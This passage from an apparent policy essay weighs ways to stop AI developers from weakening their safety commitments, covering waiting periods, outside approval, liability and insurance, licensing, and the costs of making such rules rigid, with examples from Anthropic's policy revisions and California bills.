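According to Gallagher, one of the main gaps in current law is that companies face no barrier to weakening a commitment. A law could create one by requiring a company to publish its reasons before a change takes effect, wait for a fixed period, or get approval from someone outside its management. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish its reasons, but allows it to do so up to 30 days after the change.

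Notice periods are good at delaying changes made under immediate pressure, but much less useful against a company that plans ahead. A 90-day waiting period would have delayed Anthropic's change of May 2025, when the company narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put that standard into effect. It would not have saved Anthropic's promise to pause. The company published its rewritten rules in late February 2026, so they would have applied from late May, more than five months before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

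Outside approval would be a stronger barrier. Anthropic's board must currently consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, and the company could require the Trust's consent instead. A regulator could hold the same power over companies that have no such body.

Letting companies strengthen a rule immediately and requiring approval only to weaken one would be sensible but hard to apply, because many revisions do both. Anthropic's February rewrite removed the promise to pause but added regular risk reports, so a reviewer would have had to decide whether the policy as a whole was weaker. If companies could choose which parts to submit, they would tend to describe their revisions as improvements.

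A company may also reinterpret a rule it can no longer rewrite. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been permanent, the people assessing its models would have faced more of the pressure that Karnofsky described. A limit on revision therefore works best if someone independent also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Another approach is to choose rules that people will still want to keep later. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which people learn about a technology's effects both by expanding it and by waiting. The paper compares ways of regulating the technology by how well each performs in the worst case across what people might learn or prefer.

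They find that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology can grow per unit of time, gives the best worst-case results. It is also the only such mechanism that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator has no reason to abandon the plan halfway through. This gives some theoretical support to Amodei's preference for slowing down over stopping. But a regulator would still need a good way to measure AI's growth, and the disagreement over loss shows how hard that is.

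### Making companies pay for harm

Under liability law, a company that causes harm through carelessness may have to compensate the victims. This has an advantage over SB 53 because a court can judge whether the company took reasonable care, whatever its framework required, so the company can't avoid that test by deleting or weakening a promise.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI regulation should add to existing liability rather than replace it, and that following an AI law should not protect a company from claims. Mowshowitz agrees and calls liability a vital tool, but says it isn't enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

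A company may have too little financial reason to buy a safeguard when a catastrophe would cost more than the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $200 million would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an expected $250 million in damage, so it is worth buying. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, the safeguard saves it only $50 million in expected payments, so a company that considers only money won't buy it.

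A law could make commitments harder to abandon by requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer might then charge less to a company with better safeguards, inspect those safeguards, and raise the price if the company weakened its framework. The company would pay for a broken or withdrawn promise immediately instead of after an accident. However, insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and none exist for AI catastrophes. They might refuse to cover the largest risks or charge so much that only the richest developers could continue.

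Liability could also make companies less open. If a company reports that its monitoring has failed, people who later sue it can use the report as evidence, so its lawyers may advise it to investigate less or write less down. Legislators could give prompt and honest reports some protection, as long as the protection didn't excuse the underlying failure.

### A legal power to block a model

The most direct remedy is to require a licence. A developer would have to satisfy a public authority before releasing a model, and the authority could refuse. The company could still rewrite its own framework or interpret it generously, but it couldn't release the model without permission. The company would also have to produce evidence, whereas the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have required the government to prove an imminent catastrophe.

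OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, as CSIS notes, but lawmakers have mostly moved the other way since then. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which was one of the bill's most controversial parts. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contain that requirement. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones, closer to what companies already did, became law.

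Power over releases alone would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. To cover such cases, the authority would need power over training and internal use, which would require it to make far more decisions and have much closer access to the company's work. It would also need staff who could assess a new model quickly, because a six-month review might hold back useful defensive tools along with dangerous ones.

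Licensing also concentrates power in the authority. Large companies can handle long applications more easily than small ones, and may persuade officials to adopt rules that suit them. A government could refuse a licence for political reasons, or approve a dangerous model to stay ahead of another country. Public reasons and a right of appeal would reduce these risks, though some evidence would have to stay secret.

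### What firmer rules could cost

There is a serious case for leaving commitments easy to change. Singer and colleagues' evidence dilemma applies here too, because a rule written too early may lock in bad practice. For example, if a law had adopted Anthropic's old three-month testing limit, the company might have had to keep following it after finding it counterproductive.

Companies may also promise less if they can't change their commitments later. Suppose a developer is considering ten safeguards, three of which it already uses, and expects two of the others to prove unworkable but doesn't know which. It may promise all ten if it can withdraw two later, but only the three it already uses if it can't. A ban on withdrawing commitments would then leave the public with three promised safeguards instead of eight.

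This objection applies mainly to promises that companies write themselves. A company can't respond to a compulsory standard by promising less, although it can lobby for a weaker one. The objection also applies much more to technical details than to procedures. A company may learn from experience that a biology test is useless, but it is less likely to learn that it should hide changes to its rules or switch off its monitoring.

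Lawmakers could separate a rule's purpose from its technical details. For instance, they could make a company's duty to stop difficult to remove, but let an independent body update the tests that trigger it. The company could not then use a bad test as a reason to drop the duty, because the body could replace the test.
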